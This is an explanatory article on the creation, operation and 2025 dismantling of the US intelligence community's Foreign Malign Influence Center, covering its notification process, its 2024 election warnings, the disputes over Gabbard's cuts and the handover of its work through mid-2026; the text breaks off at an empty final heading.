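# The 2025 dismantling of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center

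## What the Center was and what it did, 2017 to 2024

The Foreign Malign Influence Center was a small US intelligence office that pulled together what the government knew about foreign attempts to sway American voters and public opinion. It belonged to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies under a director of national intelligence (DNI). Congress created ODNI in 2004, after the agencies failed to share intelligence before the September 11, 2001, attacks. The Center opened in September 2022 and worked through one presidential election, in 2024. In August 2025 the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would reduce its functions and spread them across other offices. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described this as a dismantling.

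### From the 2016 election to a new office

In January 2017 the intelligence agencies published a joint assessment of Russia's effort to influence the 2016 presidential election. They concluded that one of Russia's aims was to "undermine public faith in the U.S. democratic process." The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces the Center to that finding in *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024).

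Voters learned the full scale of the Russian operation only after the 2016 election. David Kirkpatrick, a New Yorker writer who reported on the Center, discussed why on the radio program Fresh Air, in *This agency is trying to protect elections from adversaries* (2024). His best explanation was that President Obama and his aides worried that a forceful warning about Russian help for Donald Trump would look like Obama interfering on behalf of Hillary Clinton. Much of what ODNI built afterwards was meant to settle in advance who decides whether to warn the public and how they decide.

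The first piece of the Center was the post of election threats executive, which DNI Daniel Coats created on July 19, 2019. The executive would advise the DNI on threats to elections and coordinate the agencies' work on them, according to Intelligence Community News' *DNI Daniel Coats establishes IC election threats executive*. Coats appointed Shelby Pierson, who had been the crisis manager for election security in 2018. In 2020 Pierson briefed lawmakers behind closed doors on Russian efforts in Trump's favor, and the AP later reported that an angry Trump berated the DNI at the time and then replaced him. The post survived, and two officials share its duties in 2026, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*.

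Congress authorized the Center on December 20, 2019, through a provision by Senators Klobuchar and Reed. In their *Letter to Joseph Maguire*, the senators then asked the acting DNI for a progress report. Two years later the Center still had no opening date, and the AP found that intelligence officials and lawmakers disagreed about its mission, budget and size. Some ODNI leaders had wanted a "virtual center" with no office. One person involved said that William Evanina, then head of ODNI's counterintelligence center, had offered to take on the work, and that ODNI had not accepted. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the idea, but even before the Center opened he saw "legitimate questions" about how large it should be and whether it would duplicate existing work.

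Congress established the Center in 2019, according to the statute and the Congressional Research Service, and the DNI activated it on September 23, 2022. Press accounts tend to date its creation to 2022, as Fresh Air did, though one 2024 report dated it to 2021.

### The legal basis

Section 3059 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Malign Influence Center*, made the Center the government's primary organization for analyzing and integrating intelligence on foreign malign influence. It gave the Center access to all the government's intelligence on the subject and required it to warn policymakers and Congress. The Center's staff were to come from every part of the intelligence community. Its director reported to the DNI and had to submit a report to Congress at least once a year.

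Congress amended the section on December 23, 2022, dropping "Response" from the original name, Foreign Malign Influence Response Center, and setting conditions for closure. The DNI may terminate the Center only after December 31, 2028, and only after sending the intelligence committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees a written determination. The determination must describe in detail which other offices can and will do the Center's work, and include a plan and timeline for winding down.

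The Congressional Research Service calls this clause a "sunset," but the Center does not expire automatically in 2028; it stays unless the DNI acts to end it. Just Security attributes the 2028 limit to the 2019 law, but Congress added it three years later. The clause is stricter than the neighboring section of the U.S. Code, which covers national intelligence centers in general and lets the DNI terminate one at any time, without conditions.

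Congress defined foreign malign influence broadly, as any hostile effort by a covered government, or with its substantial support, to influence American public opinion, elections, or the policies of federal, state or local government. The effort can be overt or covert. Russia, Iran, North Korea and China are covered, and the director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center could add others. The Center's *FMI Primer* (2024) defined the term more narrowly by method ("subversive, undeclared, coercive, and criminal activities") but more broadly by actor, since it included non-state actors. A hostile but openly signed editorial in a foreign state newspaper could meet Congress's definition but not the Center's.

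The primer also separates election influence from election interference. Influence aims to change what voters think of a candidate or of the election process. Interference targets the ability to hold the election by attacking voter rolls, voting machines or the count. The intelligence agencies assessed that no foreign government attempted interference in 2020 or 2022, and ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) reported no such efforts in that cycle up to that point. Nearly everything the Center dealt with was therefore influence. The distinction can blur, as it did in 2020 when Iran used voter data to intimidate people without changing any votes. Kirkpatrick told Fresh Air that Iran obtained a list of roughly 100,000 Democrats and sent them threats that seemed to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group.

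### How a report became a warning

About two dozen people worked at the Center in October 2024, according to Kirkpatrick's New Yorker article (listed on Magzter as *Foreign Influencers*). The Congressional Research Service's profile gives no budget. Jessica Brandt, the Center's first director, came from outside the intelligence community. In 2021, as a researcher at the Brookings Institution, she told the AP that the government was not organized to build "a coherent threat picture."

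The Center had too few people to collect its own intelligence, so it relied on what the intelligence agencies collected. Its Mission Management unit looked for gaps in that collection and worked to fill them. Analytic Integration combined the agencies' reporting into warnings and assessments, alongside the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that writes assessments for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Partner Engagement dealt with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, companies and civil society. The election threats executive was also part of the Center.

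When an analyst at any of the 18 agencies came across a suspected foreign operation, that agency's election security lead reviewed it and decided whether to "nominate" it. These leads were career officials, not political appointees, as ODNI staff told The Washington Times (2024). A nomination had to be foreign in origin, specific, actionable and "severe," the last a matter of judgment, according to a Recorded Future News report from June 2024 that The Cyber Post carried. It then entered the notification framework, the procedure for deciding whether to tell a target, officials or the public. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* sets out three stages:

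1. ODNI convened a Credibility Assessment Group of experts from several intelligence agencies, who judged how far to trust the intelligence.
2. Where that was warranted, an Experts Group considered whether to notify anyone, and whether to do so privately or publicly. Its members were senior representatives of the same agencies and of the departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security. If they recommended a private notice, the FBI or Homeland Security delivered it and the process ended there.
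3. If they recommended a public notice, the DNI convened a Leaders Group: the attorney general, the secretaries of those other three departments and of State, and the heads of the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the agency that helps state and local officials protect elections. This group decided whether to go public, what to announce and which agency would announce it.

Officials had to weigh the risk to intelligence sources, how specific the information was, and whether notice could reasonably be expected to blunt the operation. The first public version of the framework, which ODNI released in November 2019, before the Center existed, stated that exposure might deter an operation or spread the adversary's message further, CyberScoop reported. The framework also barred partisan considerations and any intent to censor or chill speech that the First Amendment protects.

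The whole process took about a week on average and less than 24 hours in an emergency. At least one senator called it a "bureaucratic nightmare." An ODNI official replied that the agencies should act "thoughtfully and carefully" rather than rush to judgment. Then-DNI Haines (2024) told senators in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* that most notices were private. ODNI would not say how many there were, but officials told reporters in June 2024 that the past year had brought more than any previous year. Until then, the framework had produced one public warning, about the Iranian emails of 2020.

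The design only partly solved the problem of 2016. Career staff controlled what went into the process, but cabinet members and agency heads, nearly all chosen by the president, still decided whether to publish information that could help or hurt the president's party. They would at least have a written assessment from career experts, which is harder to ignore quietly.

The Center's powers were limited to information, and it passed on what it knew without taking further action itself. It did not track domestic groups. State and local officials ran the elections, while the FBI investigated crimes and led the response to hacking. The Center also did not take down posts, and Just Security, defending it against later charges of censorship, wrote that it never recommended censoring a source. Haines had told senators she did not want to be the arbiter of fact and fiction for voters.

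### What it told the public in 2024

ODNI issued public updates through the 2024 campaign, including at 100, 60, 45 and 15 days before the vote, and briefed reporters on them. Kirkpatrick wanted far more detail than he got but called the briefings "quite radical" for intelligence agencies.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) ranked Russia as the predominant threat. Russia was hiring commercial firms to disguise its role and building networks of American and other Western personalities to spread its messages. Iran was working to influence the presidential race, and China probably was not, although the agencies were watching for Chinese attempts to damage congressional and other down-ballot candidates.

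ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) focused on AI. It reported that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video, in line with its wider effort to boost Trump and denigrate Kamala Harris. Iran used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish, aimed at voters across the political spectrum. China used AI-generated news anchors, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to stir arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but did not use AI to try to sway the election's outcome. An ODNI official told reporters that the agencies saw AI as "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool" (Michigan Public, 2024).

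That judgment applied to September 2024 and the tools available that year. ODNI tied the risk to conditions that could change, including whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions built into commercial AI tools or develop sophisticated models of their own. It had also prepared for worse, and Haines described a group of media forensics specialists who could check suspect recordings. She pointed to Slovakia, where a fake audio clip of a candidate discussing vote-rigging had surfaced two days before the 2023 election. The candidate lost narrowly, but nobody has shown that the clip was the reason.

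The most serious operation that the agencies exposed in 2024 was a hack, and their statements about it do not mention AI. On August 19, ODNI, the FBI and CISA said Iran was behind the recently reported effort to compromise Trump's campaign, and that Iranians had also sought access to people close to both parties' campaigns. On September 18, ODNI and the same partners added that the hackers had emailed stolen Trump material in late June and early July to people then associated with Joe Biden's campaign, and had kept sending such material to news organizations. The agencies had no information that the Biden associates replied. These warnings concerned harm to Trump, which is relevant to any claim that the agencies' 2024 effort served only one side.

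### The Pennsylvania ballot video

On October 24, 2024, a video spread on X showing someone's hands opening what looked like mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The person tore up the ones marked for Trump, cursing him, and set aside those for Harris. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024).

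Bucks County officials countered the video within three hours, according to an AP story on iNFOnews, *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots*. The envelopes and ballots were not the kind the county uses. The county's Republican Party also called the video fake. The same day, Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russian network that stages videos and hides their origin by spreading them through influencers and phony news sites. Linvill recognized the X account that had spread the video. The same account had been the first to share an earlier false accusation against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz.

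On Friday, ODNI, the FBI and CISA announced that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video, and noted that local officials had already debunked it. When Kirkpatrick asked why they had singled out this one fake among so many, intelligence officials told him that they went by the severity of the intelligence, not the severity of the misinformation. A week later, on November 1, ODNI and its partners attributed to Russia a second video, in which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in Georgia.

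The Bucks County video appears to have been made with an actor and props, although Just Security lists it among "deepfake videos," meaning realistic fakes made with AI. The joint statement does not mention AI, and the AP called the video staged. Linvill told PolitiFact that the performer seemed to have a West African accent and that Storm-1516 routinely hires actors from the immigrant community in St. Petersburg, Russia. ODNI had already described another video, of a woman falsely accusing Harris of a hit-and-run, as staged by Russian influence actors. Microsoft traced that video to Storm-1516 too.

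Just Security also credits the Center's transparency with helping to debunk the Bucks County video quickly, which is generous given the timeline. The county had debunked the video a day before the federal statement, using its knowledge of its own envelopes, and an academic had already named the likely culprit. The federal government then confirmed, with the backing of classified intelligence, that a foreign state was responsible. It is unknown how many voters that confirmation reached or whether it changed what any of them believed. An ODNI official had conceded in June that it was "impossible to measure" whether a foreign influence campaign had succeeded, and the same difficulty applies to the warnings.

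## The cuts of 2025 and the arguments over them

The Center was the last of several offices to be cut. Between February and April 2025, the Trump administration closed or cut back teams working on foreign influence at the FBI, CISA and the State Department, giving some of the same reasons Gabbard would give in August.

### Closures at the FBI, CISA and the State Department

On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in a single sentence of a Department of Justice memo, *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). Her stated aims were to free resources for more pressing priorities and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion." The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people working for foreign interests to register with the government. In the same paragraph of the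 memo, Bondi limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, making covert propaganda campaigns that involve no spying harder to prosecute under it.

CISA began putting staff on leave the same week. CyberScoop counted eight who worked, or had recently worked, on false information about elections. Dark Reading's *CISA Places Election Security Staffers on Leave* (2025) counted 17, all former state or local election officials who had trained their local counterparts. The two counts may overlap. The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, also cut about 130 CISA workers that month, including election security advisers, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

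On March 4, CISA (2025) told Representative Joseph Morelle that it had paused all its election security work pending a review. It had also ended federal funding for the network through which election offices shared warnings about threats. Newsday reported that this cut, together with one to a second cybersecurity program, came to about $10 million a year. CISA added that state and local officials would still receive threat information and the same help as other operators of critical infrastructure, such as security assessments and exercises. Election offices did, however, lose the help of election specialists. The Brennan Center reported that CISA finished the review in March and that the administration would not publish the findings. The following January, Mike Moser, a former CISA election security specialist, told CNN (2026) that the cuts were "devastating and deeply alarming for our national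 security."

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had more than 120 staff and a budget of $61 million, closed in December 2024, under President Biden, because Congress did not renew its mandate. The department moved the work to a successor office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed on April 16, 2025. Rubio said the office had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans but gave no details, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. In a 2023 lawsuit, Texas and two conservative media companies had alleged more specifically that the Global Engagement Center gave money to two organizations whose technology could make disfavored news outlets unprofitable.

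In August, Just Security's contributors described the Center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign state interference, though other offices still did some of this work alongside their main duties.

### The announcement of August 20

Gabbard announced ODNI 2.0 on August 20, 2025, in a press release, an email to staff, a three-page memo to Congress and ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. ODNI said it would be "refocusing" functions within the Center and two others, one for cyber threats and one for weapons of mass destruction and biological threats. It would move their "core functions and expertise" into the National Intelligence Council and into Mission Integration, the directorate that coordinates collection and analysis across the agencies. ODNI did not list which functions it considered core. CNN's Lillis noted in *Gabbard announces more cuts to top US intelligence agency* that it was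 unclear how much of the reorganization had already happened.

Notices went out that day, but accounts differ on when the jobs ended. ABC's Peterson (2025), in *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, gave September 23. A staff email quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard Boots Partisan Bureaucrats Embedded At Her Own Agency* gave September 30 as the effective date. A senior official told Axios that people would get about 60 days' notice, which would run to around October 19 (*Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*, 2025). Perhaps permanent employees and staff on loan from other agencies left on different schedules.

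Reporters also used different words for what was happening to the Center. Landay, writing for Reuters, described the overhaul as eliminating the Center, and Peterson described it as dissolving the Center. Barnes wrote in The New York Times that Gabbard was shrinking it. The Daily Caller News Foundation, whose reporter heard from senior ODNI officials at a roundtable, wrote that ODNI would "shutter" it.

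The law accounts for much of this. Gabbard could not abolish a center that Congress had created, as Barnes noted, and the 2028 limit was still in force. ODNI's fact sheet fits that constraint, saying it was "eliminating" two other bodies, the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group, but only "refocusing" the Center. In an AP story that Newsday carried, Emerson Brooking, who studies foreign disinformation at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, said Gabbard was terminating the Center "in all but name." Because an office can remain in the U.S. Code with hardly anyone working in it, "refocused" describes the Center's legal status, though "eliminated" is closer to what happened in practice.

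### Staff and savings

The best evidence of the practical effect comes from one official, who told Axios that the Center would lose 19 staffers. ODNI published no figure. The Center had about two dozen people in October 2024, so roughly four in five were leaving if its size hadn't changed.

There are more figures for ODNI as a whole, but they are harder to reconcile. The government classifies the exact size of the workforce. Senior officials told reporters that it had fallen from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,500 in mid-August and would fall to about 1,300. CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%* and Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* gave much the same numbers. Peterson wrote that ODNI had grown to nearly 1,850 employees. If that figure was current, it was ODNI's size in August. Barnes reported that, according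 to Gabbard's office, staff had already fallen from 1,800 to 1,300.

| Starting figure | Reported by | Cut needed to reach 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | Axios, CBS News, Defense One | 35% |
| Nearly 1,850 | Peterson | 30% |
| 1,800 | Barnes | 28% |
| About 1,500 (mid-August) | Axios, CBS News, Defense One | 13% |

None of these matches the official claims. ODNI (2025) promised a reduction of "over 40%" by the end of the fiscal year on September 30 in its press release, and "nearly 50%" in a fact sheet the same day. A 40% cut from 2,000 would leave 1,200 people, and a 50% cut would leave 1,000. Landay took the 40% to be a further cut, on top of the quarter of the staff who had already left. That would have left about 800 people, far below the officials' stated target.

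ODNI did not explain its percentages. It may have counted positions as well as people, since Axios reported that the plan included abolishing positions and leaving vacancies unfilled. The workforce stood at about 1,300 when Gabbard left office in mid-June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). On those numbers, the workforce shrank by about 35% during her tenure.

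ODNI promised savings of more than $700 million a year, of which the Center's share was "at least $7 million," or about 1%. ODNI gave figures for three other changes: $40 million from merging the National Intelligence University into a Pentagon university, $29 million from the weapons and biosecurity center and $10 million from the cyber center. The four changes total $86 million, about 12% of the promised savings. The rest is hard to trace. If 700 people left, the savings would be $1 million per departure, so most of the money would have to come from something other than salaries. Peterson reported that the cuts also targeted technology systems and programs that relied heavily on contractors, and ODNI planned to close its campus in Reston, Virginia.

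So money can't have been much of a reason for cutting this particular office. The case for it rests on ODNI's other arguments.

### Whether the Center was redundant

ODNI wrote in the fact sheet that the Center was redundant because units in the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads work against foreign spying and leaks, already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans.

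Warner, a Democrat, had raised the same worry before the Center opened. In September 2025, unnamed current and former officials cited by Defense One (2025) also agreed that some reforms could help by removing bureaucratic barriers to sharing intelligence.

Brooking answered that overlap among the agencies was the reason to have a center, which "was supposed to solve for redundancy." He said somebody had to go through assessments from across the government and notify decision-makers, a job he called "both important and extremely boring."

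ODNI and Brooking were largely talking about different jobs. Three offices can all monitor the same Russian network without any of them being responsible for reconciling their findings and taking them through the notification framework. ODNI showed that other offices did the monitoring, but its fact sheet did not identify one that already reconciled the findings. Brooking's point establishes only that someone must do this work, not that it requires a separate center with its own director. Gabbard was also proposing to keep the core functions, though it was unclear what those were.

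Much therefore depended on the offices that would inherit the work, and there were reasons to doubt them. Defense One reported that Gabbard had fired two top officials of the National Intelligence Council in May, after the council contradicted Trump's claims that Venezuela's president was overseeing a violent gang. In the same fact sheet, ODNI listed the priorities of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center as security clearance reform, counterintelligence threats and leak investigations. The list did not include foreign influence on public opinion, though officials might have counted it under counterintelligence.

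### The censorship charge and the laptop story

ODNI's most serious accusation was that the previous administration had used the Center and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech and to censor political opponents. ODNI said it had found evidence of a multi-year relationship between the Center and social media companies, which "may have been used to weaponize intelligence against Americans."

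ODNI's one example was an October 2020 New York Post story based on the contents of a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. Shortly before Twitter removed the story, according to ODNI, the Center ("then the Election Threats Executive") had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to it.

This account does not fit the dates. In October 2020 the Center had not yet opened, and only the election threats executive was at work. Trump was president, Joe Biden was a candidate, and the DNI was John Ratcliffe, who later became Trump's CIA director. If officials in that office acted improperly, they did so under the first Trump administration, and the episode cannot show how "the previous administration" used the Center.

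ODNI also cited no email, meeting record or witness in the fact sheet, and it does not appear to have published any such evidence since. Without it, the meaning of "coordinated" is unclear. Officials might have asked Twitter to take the story down, which would be a serious matter. They might instead have passed on a general warning about Russian hacking, or sat in a meeting where the companies discussed what to do. The Daily Caller News Foundation went further than ODNI, writing that the Center had coordinated with the companies "to suppress news stories" about the laptop.

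Conservatives have a better-documented complaint about the FBI. Its officials met with the platforms repeatedly before the 2020 election and told them to expect a Russian hack-and-leak operation, and House Republicans argue that this primed the companies to suppress a true story. People who hold that view would understandably be suspicious of any intelligence office with contacts at Facebook, but those meetings are evidence about the FBI's conduct rather than the center's.

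Defenders of the Center rejected the censorship charge. The three outlets often cited for this view published two pieces between them. One was a Just Security article that also ran on the site of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a German Marshall Fund program that works on foreign interference. The other, a commentary in The Cipher Brief, argued that Gabbard "falsely equates" the Center's work with censorship. These writers relied mostly on the Center's public work, in which it named foreign operations and left people to draw their own conclusions. The Center's job also included private dealings with companies, and no one has published a full account of those, so the defenders can't prove that they involved no censorship. The burden of proof is on ODNI, though, since it made the accusation and has the files.

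By May 2026 the official language had become milder. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) paraphrased ODNI as arguing that the old structure "raised constitutional concerns" over coordination with social media companies.

### "Hyper-focus" and the 2017 assessment

ODNI also complained of a "hyper-focus on election-related work," which it said began in January 2017 with an intelligence assessment it called "manufactured." The assessment had concluded that Vladimir Putin ordered an influence campaign to help Trump win. Gabbard had spent July 2025 attacking it and accused Obama administration officials of a "treasonous conspiracy."

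Much of Gabbard's case concerned votes. In its July material, ODNI pointed to a draft of the President's Daily Brief from December 8, 2016, which stated that no Russian or criminal actors had affected vote counts. Officials pulled the draft hours before publication, citing "new guidance." Gabbard argued that the draft contradicted what the agencies announced a month later.

The draft and the January assessment do not contradict each other, because the draft was about interference with the vote count and the assessment was about influence on voters. FactCheck.org called Gabbard's argument misleading for this reason in *Gabbard's Misleading 'Coup' Claim*. Obama officials had never claimed that Russian hackers changed votes, as Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported. The agencies had concluded that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee and spread the stolen emails to hurt Hillary Clinton.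 Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called Gabbard's version "a little sleight of hand," Defense One (2025) reported.

ODNI had a more relevant objection about Putin's motives. It said the assessment had left out reliable reporting that some Russian intelligence officials were planning for a Clinton victory, and that others thought neither candidate would respect Russian interests. This is weak evidence against the disputed finding, since a government can prefer one candidate while preparing for the other to win. Landay noted that bipartisan Senate reports, and a recent review that Ratcliffe ordered at the CIA, had confirmed the findings on 2016.

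The administration's supporters had other reasons to distrust the agencies' work on elections. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited a 2021 finding by an intelligence ombudsman that CIA officials had downplayed Chinese interference in the 2020 election because they opposed Trump's China policy.

This has little bearing on the Center, which opened more than five years after the 2017 assessment. The narrower complaint about its focus is partly fair, because its best-known public work was about elections even though its legal remit was wider. But Gabbard could have widened that focus without removing most of the staff.

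### Reactions in August and September

Congress split along party lines, though most members focused on the size of ODNI and said little about the Center. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed a step back toward ODNI's "original size, scope, and mission." In June he had introduced a bill that would go much further, capping ODNI's full-time staff at 650, half of Gabbard's target. His House counterpart, Rick Crawford, praised Gabbard for going after redundancy and politicization.

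On August 25, ODNI published praise for its cuts in *ICYMI* (2025), which quoted 14 members of Congress by name. None of them mentioned the Center. Senator James Lankford said that Congress had not created ODNI to "grow into its own bureaucracy," and Senator Rand Paul wrote "Clean up on aisle Deep State." Representative Claudia Tenney came closest to the charges against the Center, saying that the intelligence community had "colluded with Big Tech to censor Americans."

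Neither did Warner, by then the committee's top Democrat, in his first response. He agreed that ODNI needed "thoughtful reform" but objected to Gabbard as the person to carry it out, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair on Director Gabbard's Plan to Slash* (2025). The day before, she had revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, many of whom had worked on Russia or on foreign threats to elections, as Barnes reported. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, Himes similarly complained of a "pattern of deeply concerning actions," beginning with the clearances. About a year after Gabbard's confirmation, the two men did object to the loss of the Center specifically, writing to her that she had dismantled "the product of bipartisan legislation in 2019," according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's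 *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard's Presence in Fulton County*.

People who had worked on or studied these threats were more direct about the Center. The officials who told Defense One they favored some reform also said the way the cuts were made would hobble the intelligence community for years, citing the closure of the Center and the cyber center as examples. Just Security's contributors called the decision "a gift to America's adversaries." They expected no bipartisan effort to save the Center, although a year earlier senators of both parties had agreed in an open hearing that hostile governments were trying to undermine confidence in American elections. They advised Congress to make the administration specify which agencies would now track each threat and who would coordinate them.

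Some Democrats connected the cut to AI. On September 5, The Spokesman-Review quoted Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was concerned that AI would let China run more sophisticated influence campaigns. Gabbard's own office had warned in March that China was trying to expand such activities.

Ten days later, with elections less than 60 days away, Warner and Senator Alex Padilla wrote to Gabbard. Padilla and Warner (2025) asked her for an intelligence briefing before October 10 on the threats. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025), they also wanted a plan for defending the 2025 and 2026 elections against cyberattacks. In the letter, they mentioned the Center only as the subject of a "review" they knew about from "public reports."

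## Who took over the work, September 2025 to summer 2026

Terminating the Center would have legally required Gabbard to tell Congress in writing which offices would take over its work. She avoided this requirement by moving the Center's functions elsewhere while formally keeping it in existence. ODNI does not appear to have published such an account. The best available information comes from the August 2025 fact sheet, a few statements by ODNI's spokesperson, and press reports from spring 2026.

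### Where each function went

In August 2025 ODNI named the National Intelligence Council and Mission Integration to take over the Center's work. By May 2026 Nextgov was reporting that "many" of the Center's responsibilities had gone to the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Both accounts may be right, since Nextgov did not say that all of the responsibilities had gone to those two offices.

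| What the Center did | Holder by summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint analysis of the agencies' reporting | The National Intelligence Council, according to both ODNI and Nextgov |
| Election threats executive | Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, jointly |
| Convening the experts who consider notifications | Probably Mastro and Cangialosi, since the executive normally oversees that group |
| Coordinating collection and finding gaps in it | Probably Mission Integration, which does this for other subjects |
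| Contact with companies and outside groups | No known holder |
| Annual report to Congress on foreign malign influence | No known holder |

Joint analysis was the easiest function to move because the National Intelligence Council had already worked on assessments alongside the Center. ODNI may have meant to end the Center's outside contacts, since it had cited dealings with social media companies as a reason for cutting the Center.

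In the summer of 2026, lawmakers tried to give some of this outreach to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would expand that office's role in sharing threat information with state and local governments. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in the government's engagement with leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks. It directed the office and the FBI to brief those firms and ask what they were seeing, including foreign governments' use of their products to make synthetic media for influence campaigns. The committee did not connect the gap to the loss of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, and the gap may be older.

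The Brennan Center argued in *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) that the reassignment had caused "fragmentation." That is plausible when two or three offices share work that one used to do, but the Brennan Center gave no example of a warning that failed to get through because of the split.

### What Congress did to the statute

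Three weeks before Gabbard's announcement, the Senate Intelligence Committee had proposed ending the Center by law, as its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes. The bill would have given the DNI 90 days to submit a plan for closing the Center, barred the closure from starting until at least a year after the bill became law, and required it to be finished within 455 days. It would also have moved the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which eventually took over some of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work, from ODNI to the FBI.

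Neither proposal became law. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), dated December 18, 2025, includes that year's intelligence authorization act as Division F. Nothing in it abolishes, transfers or changes the Center. The Senate committee's timetable would have delayed the start of the wind-down until at least December 2026, a month after the midterms and more than a year after most of the Center's staff were due to leave.

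Congress ordered the DNI to terminate the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, one of the other two centers that Gabbard had "refocused," within 180 days. It rewrote the law so that the center's duties passed to the DNI, and it required a report on the status of those duties and on what had happened to everyone who worked there on August 1, 2025. It did not require a similar report on the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Congress also removed the DNI's general authority to create new national intelligence centers, so a future director would need Congress's help to use that authority to rebuild something similar.

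The version of *50 U.S.C. § 3059* updated on April 6, 2026, still established the Center and showed no amendment since 2022, so the 2028 limit on terminating the Center still applied. Congress gave no reason in the act for leaving the section unchanged. Negotiators may have wanted to keep the Center available for a later director, or they may have seen no need to abolish an office that Gabbard had already largely emptied. The act also does not settle whether a DNI may remove the duties that the law assigns to a legally required office.

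The Senate Intelligence Committee seems to have dropped the idea of repeal. Its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), reported on May 20, 2026, would abolish several of the small offices and programs on the committee's 2025 list, such as the intelligence community's chief data officer, but this time the Center is not among them. The House committee approved its own bill on July 20, and its summary of the bill does not mention the Center. Neither bill had become law by early August. Congress tends to fold such bills into the annual defense act at the end of the year, as CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* noted.

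### The election threats executive

For months nobody outside the government seemed to know whether there was an election threats executive for the midterms, though ODNI might have filled the post without announcing it. In May 2026 reporters learned that Gabbard had chosen Mastro and Cangialosi to share the job, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. Mastro was an official at the National Intelligence Council, and Cangialosi was deputy head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. These were the two offices that Nextgov named as the center's successors.

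The Brennan Center's *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026) objects to the choice because the first three executives were senior career intelligence professionals, whereas Gabbard had appointed a former federal law enforcement officer. The paper treats the post as having a single holder and does not say which of the two officials it means. The objection is weaker if the other official sharing the job comes from the council that writes the agencies' joint assessments.

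Mastro and Cangialosi briefed aides to the House and Senate intelligence committees behind closed doors. Two people familiar with the discussions told The Record that the pair promised to follow the existing notification framework. ODNI spokesperson Olivia Coleman said the office was providing "robust briefings, on par with efforts traditionally carried out during election years."

That comparison is hard to check because ODNI's 2024 updates were public, while the briefings reported in May 2026 were for congressional staff. Democrats on the House committee asked for more briefings, and Warner, who had not attended, called the session "pretty unsatisfying."

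Warner's larger complaint was about what would happen after the agencies found something. With CISA "decimated," he asked, "where's the distribution model to get it out to the local election officials?" This is a serious problem for private warnings, which the FBI or Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, is supposed to deliver. CISA had said local officials would still receive threat information, so its ability to warn them had shrunk but not necessarily disappeared. A public announcement that Russia had faked a video would depend much less on CISA, because ODNI could publish it directly.

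The Election Security Group, a joint team from the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was also late in starting. It had shared intelligence and run operations against foreign trolls and hackers in every general and midterm election since 2020. In spring 2026, CNN's Lyngaas reported in *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* that the group was still dormant. Former officials said it would normally be staffed and briefing Congress by that stage. General Joshua Rudd, the new head of both organizations, told senators that they were ready to set up the group "as required."

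The agencies said they were still countering foreign threats by other means, and the National Security Agency had named an election lead to take part in ODNI's wider effort. Some weeks after Rudd's testimony, The Record reported that the two organizations were expected to bring the group back. By late spring, officials were therefore rebuilding some of the federal election effort, though later than in previous cycles.

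### The 2026 threat assessment

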